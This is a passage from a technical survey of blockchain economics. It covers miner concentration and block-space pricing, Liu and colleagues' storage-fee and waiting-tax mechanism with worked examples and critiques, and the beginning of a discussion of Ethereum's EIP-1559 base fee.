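Edge and cloud together: γ(1 − β)/P꜀

where γ = R(N − 1)/N. Multiplying each seller's quantity by its price and adding the results gives γ again, the same total as with a single seller. The two providers are dividing a fixed sum, and the cloud price alone determines how much computing power the network has.

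Jiang and colleagues also find in simulations that the sellers' combined revenue hardly changes with the cloud's price. This is weak support for the formula, because each miner in the simulation has a budget of 200 but would spend 800 without that limit, and budgets that tight would keep total spending constant in almost any model.

*An Overlapping Coalition Game Approach for Collaborative Block Mining* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) lets miners join several groups, each of which pools its members' transactions and computing power. The groups compete in the same contest. The provider's profit rises quickly at low prices and flattens above a price of about 50, well below the price cap of 500. The earlier formula predicts this shape. With a unit cost of 0.8 and fixed groups, it implies that a price of 50 earns more than 98 percent of the highest possible profit.

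Letting miners join several groups instead of one raises the combined payoff of the miners and the provider by about 13 to 18 percent. Payments to the provider cancel out of this total, so most of the gain has to come from higher transaction fees, which larger groups can earn because they have more transactions to choose from. Users pay those fees, and the model doesn't include their payoffs.

### Miners who buy space and sell it to users

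In all of these models, the miners' prize is taken as given. But part of it comes from fees, which miners can influence by refusing low-fee transactions. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (Levy, Weinberg and Zhou, 2025) studies this with a game in which miners move before users. The protocol offers a fixed amount of block space, Q, and divides it among miners in proportion to the computing power they buy. It may also pay a block reward in the same proportions. Each miner auctions its space and can refuse bids below a minimum. Users see these minimums before they bid, and winning users pay what they bid.

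Users in this model are patient and don't care which miner includes their transaction. They go wherever space is cheapest, so all successful users pay the same price. The lowest possible price is the market-clearing price, at which users want exactly Q units.

Suppose that 1 − x units of space find buyers at a price x, and that processing transactions costs nothing. The market-clearing price is then 1 − Q. A miner with a share s of the space can push the price above this level by leaving some of its space empty. If the others sell everything they have, its revenue at price x is

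x(1 − x − (1 − s)Q)

which is highest at x = (1 − (1 − s)Q)/2. This is above the market-clearing price only if s is greater than 1/Q − 1. When Q = 3/4, for instance, a miner needs more than a third of the space to gain from a higher price.

| Miners' shares | Price | Space sold |
|---|---|---|
| One miner has everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

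The price is the same in the second and third rows because the miner with half of the space sets it, whether the other half belongs to one rival or two. Levy and colleagues prove more generally that whether the market can clear depends on demand, costs, the amount of space and the largest miner's share, but not on how the rest is divided. The largest miner's share depends only on the miners' costs of computing power, as in Arnosti and Weinberg's contest. In the third row, one miner's costs are a third lower than its rivals' (2 against 3 and 3), which raises the price that users pay by a quarter.

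Holding back space also benefits the other miners, who sell all their space at the higher price. With two equal miners, the one that sets the price earns about 0.039 after paying for computing power, while the other earns 0.059, so each would prefer that the other hold back space.

Concentration has no effect on the price if block space is scarce enough. With Q at 1/2 or less in this example, even a single miner would sell everything. The largest miner's size starts to affect the price when the protocol offers more space than a monopolist would choose to sell.

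### When no stable outcome exists

A miner in this model chooses its computing power and its minimum price together, so it can plan to buy a larger share of the block space and leave part of it empty. This can rule out any pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no miner randomizes.

Suppose Q = 0.9 and there are ten equal miners. Each has 10 percent of the space, slightly below the 11 percent at which a miner would gain by leaving some space empty to raise the price. If the market clears, the price is 0.10 and each miner earns a profit of 0.0009. But one miner could buy enough computing power to get 41 percent of the space, then sell about 26 percent and leave 15 percent empty. The price would rise to about 0.235 and that miner's profit to 0.0043. The market-clearing outcome is therefore not an equilibrium, and no other outcome is a pure equilibrium either.

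Levy and colleagues derive an exact condition for the case without block rewards or processing costs. Let k(z) be the revenue from selling only a fraction z of the space, divided by the revenue from selling all of it. The market clears in equilibrium if and only if the largest miner's share is at most

1 − sup over z of (k(z) − 1)/(2(√(k(z)/z) − 1))

where "sup" means the highest value that the expression reaches or approaches for z between 0 and 1. For Q = 3/4 the limit is a third, as before. For Q = 0.9 it is only about 6 percent, so the market needs at least 17 equal miners.

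They also give a simpler condition that is sufficient when demand meets a standard regularity requirement. If D(0) is the amount of space users would take at a price of zero, the market clears whenever the largest share is at most

1 − 1/(D(0)/Q − 1)

If users would take three times the available space for free, for example, a largest miner with up to half of it is harmless.

In the paper's example without an equilibrium, three equal miners divide one unit of space, which is as much as users would take for free. If they sold it all, the price would be zero, so one miner would rather sell only half its share and raise the price to 1/6. It would then earn 1/36 in fees, but the computing power it would need in equilibrium costs 1/27, so it would do better not to mine.

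A block reward can restore stability. It doesn't change the miners' shares or the possible equilibrium prices, but it makes every miner spend more on computing power, so buying a large share just to leave space empty becomes less attractive. In the ten-miner example, a reward of 0.10 per unit of space is enough to make the market-clearing outcome an equilibrium, with users still paying a fee of 0.10 per unit.

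### What a designer can expect from more block space

Levy and colleagues take the protocol's rules as given, so their model gives the protocol no objective. A designer choosing Q would have to predict the price from how miners and users respond. With two equal miners, raising Q from 0.75 to 0.9 lowers the price only from about 0.31 to 0.28, because the miner that sets the price leaves most of the added space empty. A designer who assumed that the market always clears would expect the price to fall from 0.25 to 0.10.

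To make this prediction, the designer also has to know who counts as one miner. Arnosti and Weinberg reported in 2018 that four mining pools produced more than half of Bitcoin's blocks, although the pools didn't own most of the machines. If a pool's manager decides which transactions go into its blocks, prices depend on the pool's share rather than the shares of the machines' owners. Levy and colleagues note that Bitcoin miners typically seem to fill their blocks without setting a minimum price. Their model leaves out mergers and agreements between miners, who could together charge the monopoly price of 0.50.

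Users who need their transactions in the next block don't benefit from having many miners, because only one miner produces that block and is therefore a monopolist to them.

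## A storage fee for blockchains: how miners and users respond

In the models of the previous section, adding a transaction to a block cost a miner little or nothing. But transactions take up disk space, and every miner keeps a copy of the chain. If there are M miners, all M pay to store a transaction, while only the miner who includes it earns the fee.

Buterin (2014) described this problem in *On Transaction Fees, And The Fallacy of Market-Based Solutions* while he and others were still designing Ethereum. Suppose a transaction costs each machine $0.00001 to process and the whole network $0.05. A miner who accepts a fee of $0.00002 makes a profit of $0.00001 and leaves everyone else with $0.04999 of costs.

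Liu and colleagues estimated how far fees fell short of storage costs on Ethereum, which used proof of work at the time. A full archive of the chain grew from 385 gigabytes in February 2017 to 6 terabytes in January 2021, and keeping a copy cost about $2,000 a month. Keeping copies on 10,000 machines would cost $20 million a month, while users paid an average of $7.3 million a month in fees in the first half of 2020.

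However, this comparison assumes that every machine keeps the full archive. *A Storage Sustainability Mechanism With Heterogeneous Miners in Blockchain* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ethereum's default mode, which discards obsolete data, cost about $300 a month per machine, or $3.6 million a month for 12,000 machines. Fees averaged only $2.9 million a month in the first four months of 2020, but their average for the half-year was twice the cost.

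Liu and colleagues built their three-stage game around this problem. In Stage I, the designer offers users a high and a low fee per byte and sets a waiting tax, which users pay one another as compensation for delays. The designer wants to maximize the total payoff for users and miners, with fees that cover all the miners' storage costs. Users respond in Stage II and miners in Stage III, so the game is solved backward, starting with the miners.

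### Stage III: what a miner includes

Liu and colleagues assume that a block holds only one transaction and that storing a byte costs every miner the same amount, C. Take a waiting transaction of s bytes that offers a fee of ρ per byte. Miner m finds the next block with probability αₘ. Let xₘ be 1 if the miner tries to include the transaction and 0 if it leaves its block empty. Its expected payoff is

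αₘxₘsρ − (α₁x₁ + … + α_M x_M)sC

The miner earns the fee only if it finds the block itself, but it pays for storage no matter who finds the block. The block reward and the cost of mining don't appear because they are the same whatever the miner includes. An earlier two-stage version of the model, by Liu, Fang and colleagues, in *Economics of Blockchain Storage*, separates the part of the payoff that the miner controls:

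αₘxₘs(ρ − C) − sC × (the sum of αⱼxⱼ over all other miners j)

The last term is the cost that other miners impose on this one, which the miner cannot change. The miner therefore includes the transaction if ρ is at least C. This is its best response whatever the others do, and it is the same for large and small miners because αₘ multiplies both the fee and the miner's own storage cost. If several transactions meet this condition, the miner takes the one with the highest fee per byte, or the oldest if there is a tie.

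Storing the transaction costs the whole system MC per byte. The paper uses M = 10,000 miners, a storage cost of C = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ dollars per byte and 150 bytes per transaction. A miner therefore accepts a fee of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ dollars for a transaction that costs the system 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ dollars, 10,000 times as much. If the sender values the transaction at 10⁻⁴ dollars, the sender and the miner both gain from including it, but the system as a whole loses.

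This rule gives only the lowest fee that miners accept. Users may pay much more for faster inclusion, and in 2020 they did. Monthly fees of $7.3 million come to about 19 cents per transaction, even at 1.25 million transactions a day, the top of the range for October 2020. That is roughly 250 times the storage cost that the paper's figures imply for the whole system. The rule explains why miners don't insist on fees that cover everyone's costs, but it doesn't show that actual fees were too low.

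### Miners who look further ahead

The inclusion rule assumes that miners think only about the current block. But a transaction that one miner refuses stays in the waiting pool, and if another miner includes it later, the miner who refused it has to store the data without earning the fee.

If transactions never expire, the lowest fee that miners accept can fall below C. Suppose every other miner accepts any positive fee. A miner who refuses a transaction saves nothing, because the next miner will include it, so accepting any positive fee is also its best response. But if every other miner refuses fees below C, a miner can keep those transactions out by refusing them too, and refusing them is its best response. Both outcomes are equilibria. Liu, Fang and colleagues note in *Mechanisms Design for Blockchain Storage Sustainability* that the mining pools DwarfPool and UUPool accepted transactions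 with no fee, which a miner following the one-round rule would refuse.

Looking ahead also matters when miners have different storage costs. In their 2022 follow-up, Liu and colleagues let some miners pay a high cost per byte, C_H, and others a low cost, C_L. Transactions expire after T rounds, and a is the high-cost miners' combined share of the computing power. If the designer sets no minimum fee, high-cost miners in round t accept any fee per byte that is at least as large as both C_L and

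a^(T − t) C_H

Here a^(T − t) is the chance that high-cost miners will find all the remaining blocks. If they do, refusing the transaction keeps it off the chain for good. Otherwise, a low-cost miner includes it and everyone has to store it.

Suppose that high-cost miners have half of the computing power and pay ten times as much for storage as low-cost miners, whose cost per byte is C_L. In the last round before a transaction expires, the high-cost miners insist on 10C_L per byte. One round earlier they accept 5C_L, and two rounds earlier 2.5C_L. With four or more rounds still to come, they accept C_L, a tenth of their own cost. The follow-up treats transactions in Bitcoin and Ethereum as having no expiry, so the miners with the cheapest storage would set the minimum fee for everyone.

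A large miner might have a reason to refuse low fees. Buterin suggested that a pool with a quarter of Bitcoin's computing power could refuse fees below $0.001. Users who paid less would wait 3.3 minutes longer on average, so some of them would raise their fees. The largest miner in the previous section raised the price in a similar way, by announcing a minimum before users bid. Miners can't do that in the three-stage game, because users move first. Once a transaction with a fee of $0.0005 is waiting, a miner whose own cost is $0.00001 prefers to include it, so users wouldn't believe a threat to refuse it.

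### Stage II: two fees and two queues

Users know that miners take high-fee transactions first, so in choosing between the two fees they decide whether to pay more or wait longer. Blocks arrive at random at an average rate of μ, and each removes one transaction from the queue. A high-fee transaction goes ahead of every low-fee one, including those that have waited much longer. It can also displace a low-fee transaction already in a miner's unfinished block, because changing the block's contents doesn't set back the miner's search for a solution to the puzzle.

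High-fee transactions therefore wait only for one another. If users send them at a total rate of Λ₁, their average wait is

1/(μ − Λ₁)

This is the same formula as the delay on Başar and Srikant's link. If users also send low-fee transactions at a rate of Λ₂, these wait for an average of

μ/((μ − Λ₁)(μ − Λ₁ − Λ₂))

In a single queue without priorities, every transaction would wait 1/(μ − Λ₁ − Λ₂). A low-fee transaction waits μ/(μ − Λ₁) times as long, because new high-fee transactions take a fraction Λ₁/μ of the blocks while it waits.

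For example, suppose there are 10 blocks a minute, and users send 5 high-fee and 2.5 low-fee transactions a minute. The high-fee transactions wait 12 seconds on average and the low-fee ones 48 seconds. The average over all transactions is 24 seconds, the same as in a single queue without priority, so priority shifts waiting from high-fee to low-fee transactions without reducing the total.

Bitcoin miners do seem to rank transactions by fee. According to figures cited in the 2022 follow-up, when three large mining pools chose k transactions for a block, they took about 90 percent of the k with the highest fees per byte and less than 5 percent of those ranked below 2k.

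The assumption of one transaction per block is less realistic. Liu and colleagues set μ to 15 per second to match Ethereum's total capacity. With 1.25 million transactions a day in a single queue, the average wait would be about 1.9 seconds. Ethereum packed many transactions into a block roughly every 13 seconds, so even a transaction at the front of the queue usually waited longer than 1.9 seconds. The formulas can show how waiting changes with traffic, but not how many seconds a user will wait. The 2022 journal version allows two half-size transactions in a block and any number of fee levels. Miners still accept any fee per byte of at least C.

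### How many transactions users send

A user gains R when a transaction gets onto the chain, and pays a fee f = sρ, where s is the transaction's size in bytes and ρ is the fee per byte, plus a waiting tax of γ per unit of time. Miners won't accept a transaction with a fee per byte below C, so it would wait forever, and users don't send it.

Write h for R minus the tax, and suppose for now that everyone pays the same fee and that total traffic is Λ. User n, who sends transactions at a rate of λₙ, then earns

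λₙ(h − f − γ/(μ − Λ))

plus the tax payments that it receives from others, which don't depend on its own choice. The user sends more transactions until

h − f = γ/(μ − Λ) + γλₙ/(μ − Λ)²

The left-hand side is the user's gain from one more transaction before counting any delay. On the right, γ/(μ − Λ) is the cost of waiting for that transaction, and the other term is the cost of the delay it causes to the user's other transactions. There is no term for the delay it causes to other users, because each user ignores that effect.

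Liu and colleagues solve this condition exactly for two types of user, who get different values from a transaction. They also limit each of the N users to a rate of μ/N, so that the chain could in principle hold everything. Ethereum had between 153,000 and 537,000 active users a day in 2020, and with that many users the delay that each one causes to itself is negligible. Users who are below their limit then send transactions until

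h − f = γ/(μ − Λ)

At that point, the fee and the waiting cost use up the value of the transaction. Suppose there are 10 blocks a minute, a transaction is worth 10 coins, a minute of waiting costs 10 coins, and there is no waiting tax. If the fee is 2 coins, users send 8.75 transactions a minute and wait 48 seconds for each. The wait costs 8 coins, which together with the fee equals the transaction's value, so users gain nothing. One more transaction adds 5.6 minutes to other users' total waiting time, which costs them 56 coins. The designer can use the waiting tax to make senders take this cost into account.

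### Which fee they choose

Now give the users in this example a choice between the low fee of 2 coins and a higher one. If nobody else pays the high fee, a transaction that does has to wait only for the next block, which takes 6 seconds on average and costs 1 coin. Paying the high fee is therefore worthwhile if it is below 9. In general, users all stay with the low fee if the gap between the two fees is at least as large as the waiting cost that a single user could avoid by paying more:

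gap ≥ γ/(μ − Λ) − γ/μ

If everyone pays the high fee, they again form one queue, and the average wait is 1/(μ − Λ). A user who switched to the low fee would go to the back and let all later arrivals overtake. All users stay with the high fee if the gap is no larger than the cost of this extra wait:

gap ≤ γΛ/(μ − Λ)²

Traffic Λ differs in the two conditions because people send fewer transactions when they pay more. The next table shows the example at three levels of the high fee, with traffic and fee income per minute.

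| High fee | Sent at high fee | Sent at low fee | Wait at high fee | Wait at low fee | Miners' fee income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 30 seconds | | 40 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 12 seconds | 48 seconds | 45 |
| 9 or more | 0 | 8.75 | | 48 seconds | 17.5 |

Liu and colleagues state a simpler result, in which everyone pays the high fee if it is below a threshold and the low fee otherwise. In this example their threshold is 9, but the result fails when the high fee is 8. If everyone paid 8, they would send 5 transactions a minute and wait 12 seconds. A user who paid 2 instead would save 6 coins and wait 12 seconds longer, which costs 2 coins. Some users therefore switch, and both fees remain in use. This happens at any high fee between about 7.2 and 9.

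Real users also mix fees. Liu and colleagues report that the three users who spent the most on Ethereum fees each sent transactions for different applications at prices that differed about tenfold. The mistake doesn't affect the designer's best scheme, because that scheme sets the high fee so high that nobody pays it.

Offering a short list of fees avoids another difficulty. In the 2022 follow-up, users can choose any fee above a minimum. Each user tries to get ahead by paying slightly more than the others, so fees rise until one user prefers to pay the minimum and wait. The others can then lower their fees too, and the outbidding starts again. Liu and colleagues prove that, unless the lowest fee miners accept is high, no equilibrium exists in which every user picks a definite fee, so users have to randomize.

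### When both fees can be an equilibrium

Paying for priority becomes more attractive when others do it, because a low-fee transaction then has more competitors going ahead of it, and this can lead to several equilibria. *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* (2020) considers customers who have already joined a queue and can pay to move into a priority class. For a range of prices there are three equilibria: everyone pays, nobody pays, or a certain fraction pays. If everyone pays, the queue is first come, first served again, and the payments have not changed anyone's place in it. *Social Welfare and Price of Anarchy in Preemptive Priority Queues* (2020) finds that the outcomes in which everybody makes the same choice are stable, meaning that a small group gains nothing by behaving differently.

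The example in the table doesn't have this problem, because its users send fewer transactions when the fee rises. Users at their limit of μ/N may not. Suppose half of the users value a transaction at 10 coins and the other half at 4.5, and each half can send at most 5 transactions a minute. Blocks and waiting costs are as before, and the two fees are 2 and 3.6.

In one equilibrium, the high-value users all pay a fee of 3.6 coins per transaction and send 5 transactions a minute. Including the 12-second wait, each transaction costs them 5.6 coins. With the low fee, it would cost them 6 coins, including the longer wait. The low-value users send nothing, because both options cost more than the 4.5 coins a transaction is worth to them.

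In another equilibrium, everyone pays 2 coins. The high-value users still send 5 transactions a minute and the low-value users send 1. They all wait 15 seconds, for a total cost of 4.5 coins per transaction. A user who paid the high fee to avoid the queue would spend 4.6.

When there are several equilibria, Liu and colleagues select the one in which every user does at least as well as in any other. In this example that is the low-fee equilibrium, in which miners collect 12 coins a minute instead of 18. But the game doesn't ensure that users will reach it. If they are all already paying 3.6, none of them can save money by switching alone.

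The designer can sometimes avoid this assumption by moving the fees further apart. If the high fee were 4.1 instead of 3.6, high-value users who all paid it would have a total cost of 6.1 coins each. Any one of them could then reduce that total by paying 2 and waiting longer, so only the low-fee equilibrium would remain.

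## A storage fee for blockchains: what the designer chooses and how far the result holds

In Stage I of the model by Liu and colleagues, the designer picks the fee levels and the waiting tax that give users and miners the highest total payoff, or welfare. Fees and taxes cancel out of this total, since they only move money among users and miners. Let Λ_H be the traffic from high-value users, who gain R_H from a transaction, and Λ_L the traffic from low-value users, who gain R_L. If everyone pays the same fee and total traffic is Λ, welfare per second is

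R_H Λ_H + R_L Λ_L − MsCΛ − γΛ/(μ − Λ)

The first two terms are the value of the transactions to their senders. The third is the cost of storing them on all M miners' machines, and the last is the cost of waiting. Because fees must cover storage, every user who sends anything must pay an average of at least MC per byte.

### What a transaction should cost its sender

One more transaction, worth R to its sender, raises welfare if

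R > MsC + γ/(μ − Λ) + γΛ/(μ − Λ)²

The middle term on the right is the sender's own wait, which the sender takes into account anyway. Miners bear the storage cost, and other users bear the delay in the last term. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It leads people to act as if they bore that harm themselves, so they go ahead only when the benefit exceeds the harm. Buterin favoured such a tax on transactions in 2014, but saw difficulties in deciding who gets the revenue and in setting the amount when there is no market price to measure the harm people suffer.

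In the model, the designer knows everything it needs to calculate the amount. With two fee levels, the optimal low fee is exactly MC per byte. The high fee is R_H − γ/μ per transaction, which would use up a high-value user's entire gain even if the transaction only had to wait for the next block, so nobody pays it. The total tax on a high-value user's transaction is

R_H − MsC − γ/(μ − Λ) − γλ_H/(μ − Λ)²

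where λ_H is the rate at which one such user sends and Λ is the traffic that maximizes welfare. The formula for low-value users has R_L and λ_L instead. Both come from the users' Stage II condition: the designer works out the best traffic, then sets the tax at which users choose to send that much. If even high-value users gain no more than MsC + γ/μ from a transaction, the best traffic is zero and the scheme keeps everyone off the chain.

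Liu and colleagues prove that requiring fees to cover storage costs does not reduce welfare. A sender cares only about the sum of the fee and the tax, so the designer can raise one and lower the other by the same amount without changing anyone's behaviour. The tax may be negative, which makes it a payment to senders. The best total charge already includes the full storage cost, so the fee floor does not increase what senders pay. It only ensures that miners, rather than other users, receive the part that covers storage.

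### An example in cents

In the paper's figures, used again here, the chain handles 15 transactions per second, and storing one on all 10,000 machines costs 0.075 cents. Suppose that high-value users gain 0.18 cents from a transaction, low-value users gain 0.09 cents, and a second of waiting costs 0.005 cents. Suppose also that half of the users are of each type. Since no user may send more than μ/N transactions per second, each type can send at most 7.5 per second.

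High-value transactions are worth so much more than they cost that these users should send all 7.5. Low-value users should then add traffic until another transaction no longer raises welfare:

Λ = μ − √(γμ/(R_L − MsC)) = 15 − √5 ≈ 12.76

That leaves about 5.26 transactions per second for low-value users. With many users, the tax is about 0.103 cents on a high-value transaction and 0.0128 cents on a low-value one.

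The next table compares this outcome with two schemes that have a single fee and no tax. In the first, users pay the lowest fee that a miner accepts, which covers storage on one machine. Gains are in cents per second.

| Scheme | Low-value traffic | Average wait | Users' gain | Miners' gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee covers one machine | 7.44 | 18 seconds | 0.675 | −1.121 | −0.446 |
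| Fee covers all machines | 7.17 | 3 seconds | 0.675 | 0 | 0.675 |
| Fee covers all machines, plus tax | 5.26 | 0.45 seconds | 0.838 | 0 | 0.838 |

High-value traffic is 7.5 in every row. Most of the improvement comes from the higher fee, which stops miners from storing data at a loss. The tax then removes about two low-value transactions per second, and the wait falls from 3 seconds to less than half a second.

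### The simulations

Liu and colleagues also compare their scheme with a simulated version of the existing protocol. The average welfare gain is 33.73 percent in runs that vary users' impatience and 45.68 percent in runs that vary the value of transactions. When miners have unequal storage costs, the gain is 61.49 percent. In the 2022 journal version, they use four types of user and ten fee levels, and the average gains in the two sets of runs rise to 51.43 and 61.04 percent. The average wait falls by 61.56 percent.

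These results come from a model, and nobody has tried the scheme on real users. The best scheme cannot do worse than the existing protocol because, as the journal version points out, the designer could always choose that protocol's fees and no tax. The simulations can therefore show only how large the gain is for particular parameters, and some of those look doubtful. The journal version assumes that the most valuable transaction is worth between 0.03 and 0.4 cents to its sender. Actual users paid an average of about 19 cents in fees in the first half of 2020, nearly fifty times the top of that range. At the bottom of the range, even the most valuable transaction is worth less than it costs to store, so the optimal scheme would shut the chain down.

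The 2021 version reports that existing fees no longer cover storage once users' impatience exceeds 3.76 × 10⁻³, but this threshold is outside the stated range of the sweep, so it cannot have come from the simulation as described. The journal version changes the threshold to 1.45 × 10⁻³, which is also out of range because its sweep stops at 10⁻³. The direction of the effect still makes sense, because more impatient users send fewer transactions, which shortens the queue and gives them less reason to pay for priority.

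The 2021 version also reports a fairness index of 1, which on the usual scale means complete equality. The scheme allows this because the designer sets four tax rates, one for each combination of payer's and recipient's type, but the optimum fixes only the two totals that senders pay. The designer can therefore divide the income freely. If every sender's tax goes equally to all other users, everyone ends up with nearly the same payoff, because users gain almost nothing from their own transactions.

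### Users who barely care whether they send

That last point is a weakness as well. The calculations that follow apply the model's formulas to cases that Liu and colleagues do not work through. By the users' Stage II condition, what a user gains from each transaction, after the fee, the tax and the wait, is

γλₙ/(μ − Λ)²

which shrinks as the number of users grows. With 500,000 users in the example, a high-value user sends about 2.6 transactions a day and gains 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ dollars from each, so stopping altogether would cost this user less than a billionth of a dollar a day. Almost all of the users' gain in the table consists of tax payments they receive from others, which they would get without sending anything.

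Total traffic is still predictable, because if people send too much, the wait grows until some of them lose money and cut back. The mix of traffic has no similar correction, because the taxes leave both types of user equally close to indifference. High-value users could send 5.26 transactions per second and low-value users 7.5, and nobody would gain more than a negligible amount by changing, but welfare would be 24 percent lower. Near-ties like this one can disrupt a leader's plan in Stackelberg games generally.

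A small error in the designer's estimate of users' values does much more damage. Suppose high-value users gain 1 percent less from a transaction than the designer thinks. After the fee and the tax, they have 0.0004 cents left, enough to justify a wait of only 0.09 seconds. Low-value users can tolerate a longer wait, so they increase their traffic to the limit of 7.5 transactions per second. The wait is then 0.13 seconds, so high-value users send nothing. The 1 percent error eliminates 87 percent of the welfare the chain could have produced.

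The designer can fix this fault by charging everyone 0.0128 cents per transaction, because every transaction in the model causes the same delay, which costs other users that amount. In the optimal scheme, low-value users pay exactly this, but high-value users pay about eight times as much. The extra tax doesn't improve high-value users' behaviour, since they are already at their limit and would stay there at any lower tax. The uniform charge would therefore produce the same traffic and welfare as the optimal scheme. High-value users would keep a gain of 0.09 cents per transaction, so a 1 percent error about their values would change nothing. The same error about low-value users would cut their traffic from 5.26 to 3.76 transactions per second, but this would reduce welfare by less than 1 percent, because the lost transactions were worth little more than they cost.

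### Private types and free accounts

A single tax also removes the need to tell high-value users from low-value ones. Under the original scheme, a high-value user who passed for a low-value one would save 0.09 cents per transaction, half of what the transaction is worth. A blockchain account doesn't show how much its owner values a transaction, and a user can open a new account at any time.

Charging by what users do instead of who they are is an old idea in the economics of queues. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, study a queue of the same kind, with several classes of user who differ in demand, cost of waiting and the time their jobs take. They derive prices that lead users, each deciding for themselves, to choose the traffic and priorities that are best for the whole system.

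Free accounts cause two further problems that a uniform tax doesn't solve. First, if the limit of μ/N on each user's traffic is a rule applied to each account, high-value users can get around it by opening more accounts. With the tax still at 0.0128 cents, they would crowd out the low-value users and keep adding traffic until the wait reached 18 seconds. Welfare would fall from 0.838 to 0.19 cents per second. This problem doesn't arise if the limit only reflects how much high-value users have to send.

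The other problem is how to pay out the tax revenue. In the original scheme, users pay one another about $724 a day in taxes. If the money is split equally among all accounts and there are 500,000 users with one account each, somebody who opens another 500,000 empty accounts collects about half of it. This person also gets back about half of any tax on their own transactions, so the tax no longer reflects the harm those transactions do. A uniform tax reduces the total to about $141 a day, but the incentive to open empty accounts remains. Even if everyone is honest, each high-value transaction would trigger half a million payments of two billionths of a dollar, and recording them all on the blockchain would take far more storage than the transaction itself.

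In 2014, Buterin discussed avoiding this by destroying the revenue. Destroying coins makes the remaining ones scarcer, which benefits everyone in proportion to the coins they hold, so an owner gains nothing by splitting coins among a thousand accounts. He also sketched a way to set the fee without knowing users' values. Whoever mines a block, or a sufficiently large holder of coins, could vote to move the fee up or down by 1/65,536. If the vote in every block were for an increase, the fee would double after about 45,000 blocks, roughly a week at one block every 13 seconds. He thought miners would vote for a sensible fee only if they didn't receive it themselves.

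### Whether users already pay for delay

The case for the waiting tax rests on the claim that users of existing blockchains ignore the delay they cause. That is true when everyone pays the same fee, but Bitcoin users can choose their own fees. Aronoff, Praizner and Sabouri (2026), in *A Model and Estimation of the Bitcoin Transaction Fee*, argue that competition for priority then makes each user pay for the delay their transaction imposes on those behind it. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, in which each person pays an amount equal to the loss they cause others.

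Aronoff and colleagues recorded the pool of waiting transactions on their own Bitcoin node for just over nine weeks in 2025, taking a snapshot every 25 seconds. Users paid more when a small step up the queue saved them more time, as the theory predicts. But they used the theory to build the equation they estimated, so the data don't independently establish that fees equal the harm.

The argument also works inside the storage model, which makes it hard to dismiss. Suppose users can choose any fee above a minimum of f. A transaction at the very back of the queue delays nobody, because all the others go ahead of it. Its average wait is μ/(μ − Λ)², so users keep sending until

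R = f + γμ/(μ − Λ)²

The designer wants users to stop when R = MsC + γμ/(μ − Λ)², which is the earlier condition with its two waiting terms added together. If the minimum fee is MsC, the two conditions are identical, so a fee floor with free bidding produces the best traffic without a waiting tax. In the example, users would randomize over fees between 0.075 and 0.090 cents. On average they would pay 0.0128 cents above the floor, the same amount as the uniform tax, but miners would keep the money.

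Free bidding does well here even if the minimum fee covers only one miner's storage. Users send 14.1 transactions per second at an average fee of 0.085 cents, above the 0.075 cents it costs to store each one everywhere. Welfare is only 3.4 percent below the optimum. The large gains in the earlier table therefore depend on comparing the scheme with a protocol in which users cannot outbid one another.

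The minimum fee has a stronger justification than the waiting tax. If low-value users gained only 0.05 cents from a transaction, they would still get in under free bidding, even though each transaction would cost more to store than it was worth. A minimum fee would keep them out. In their 2022 follow-up, Liu and colleagues drop the waiting tax and rely on the minimum fee and the expiry time. In experiments on a prototype blockchain, welfare under this scheme was on average 94.5 percent higher than under a rival scheme that adjusts the time between blocks.

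### What it costs to store a byte, and who gets paid

The designer has to know C and M to set the floor. The follow-up puts the price of a solid-state drive at about $100 per terabyte, or 10⁻¹⁰ dollars per byte, a fifth of the original model's C. If that were the whole cost of storage, a floor based on the original C would be five times too high. In the example, low-value users would then send 5.26 transactions per second when 6.5 would be best, and welfare would be about 3 percent below its maximum.

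An error in M has similar effects. The follow-up counts about 12,000 miners in early 2020 instead of 10,000. With 12,000 miners, storing a transaction costs exactly what it is worth to a low-value user, 0.09 cents, so these users should send nothing. A designer who still assumed 10,000 would let them in, which would leave miners 0.19 cents per second short and reduce welfare by 3.5 percent. A designer who assumed 12,000 when there were 10,000 would wrongly exclude them and reduce welfare by 6.6 percent. These losses are modest because the affected transactions are worth about as much as they cost to store.

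Liu and colleagues suggest that users and miners could broadcast their own parameters, about 214 megabytes in all, so that everyone could calculate the right settings. But miners would gain from overstating their costs, since this raises the fee floor. If the designer counted machines to find M, miners could also raise the floor by connecting more machines. In *Mechanisms Design for Blockchain Storage Sustainability*, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer doesn't know miners' storage costs or users' tolerance of waiting. They propose auctions to draw out this information but have not designed one.

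Even a fee floor based on the right numbers would pay the wrong people, because only the miner who finds a block receives the fee. A miner with a share α of the computing power earns α × MsC per transaction on average and spends sC, so it breaks even only if α is at least 1/M, or one ten-thousandth in the example. Large mining pools would receive far more than their storage costs. Machines that store the chain without mining would receive nothing, even though the count of 10,000 includes them. The fees cover the total cost but give small operators little reason to stay, although the scheme was proposed because they were leaving.

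Miners who join later are in a similar position, because they have to store old transactions whose fees went to others. Liu and colleagues consider charging users rent for as long as their data stays on the chain, whereas Ethereum charges for storage in gas when a transaction runs. With rent, payments could adjust as the number of miners changes. But rent would also give each miner a reason to pose as several miners to collect more shares, the same problem that free accounts create for the waiting tax.

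## Ethereum's base fee: committing to a pricing rule

The storage scheme's designer has to know what transactions are worth and what they cost to store in order to set fees. Ethereum's developers instead committed to a formula that raises or lowers the price as demand changes. The formula was part of Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559 (EIP-1559), which took effect on August 5, 2021.

### From an auction to a formula

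Until then, Ethereum sold block space in a first-price auction. A simple transfer of coins uses 21,000 units of gas, and its sender offered a price per unit, usually quoted in gwei, or billionths of a coin. Producers generally filled their blocks with the highest bids, and each successful sender paid the producer what they had bid. Someone willing to pay 200 gwei would have done best to bid just above the lowest successful bid, but had to guess what that would be.

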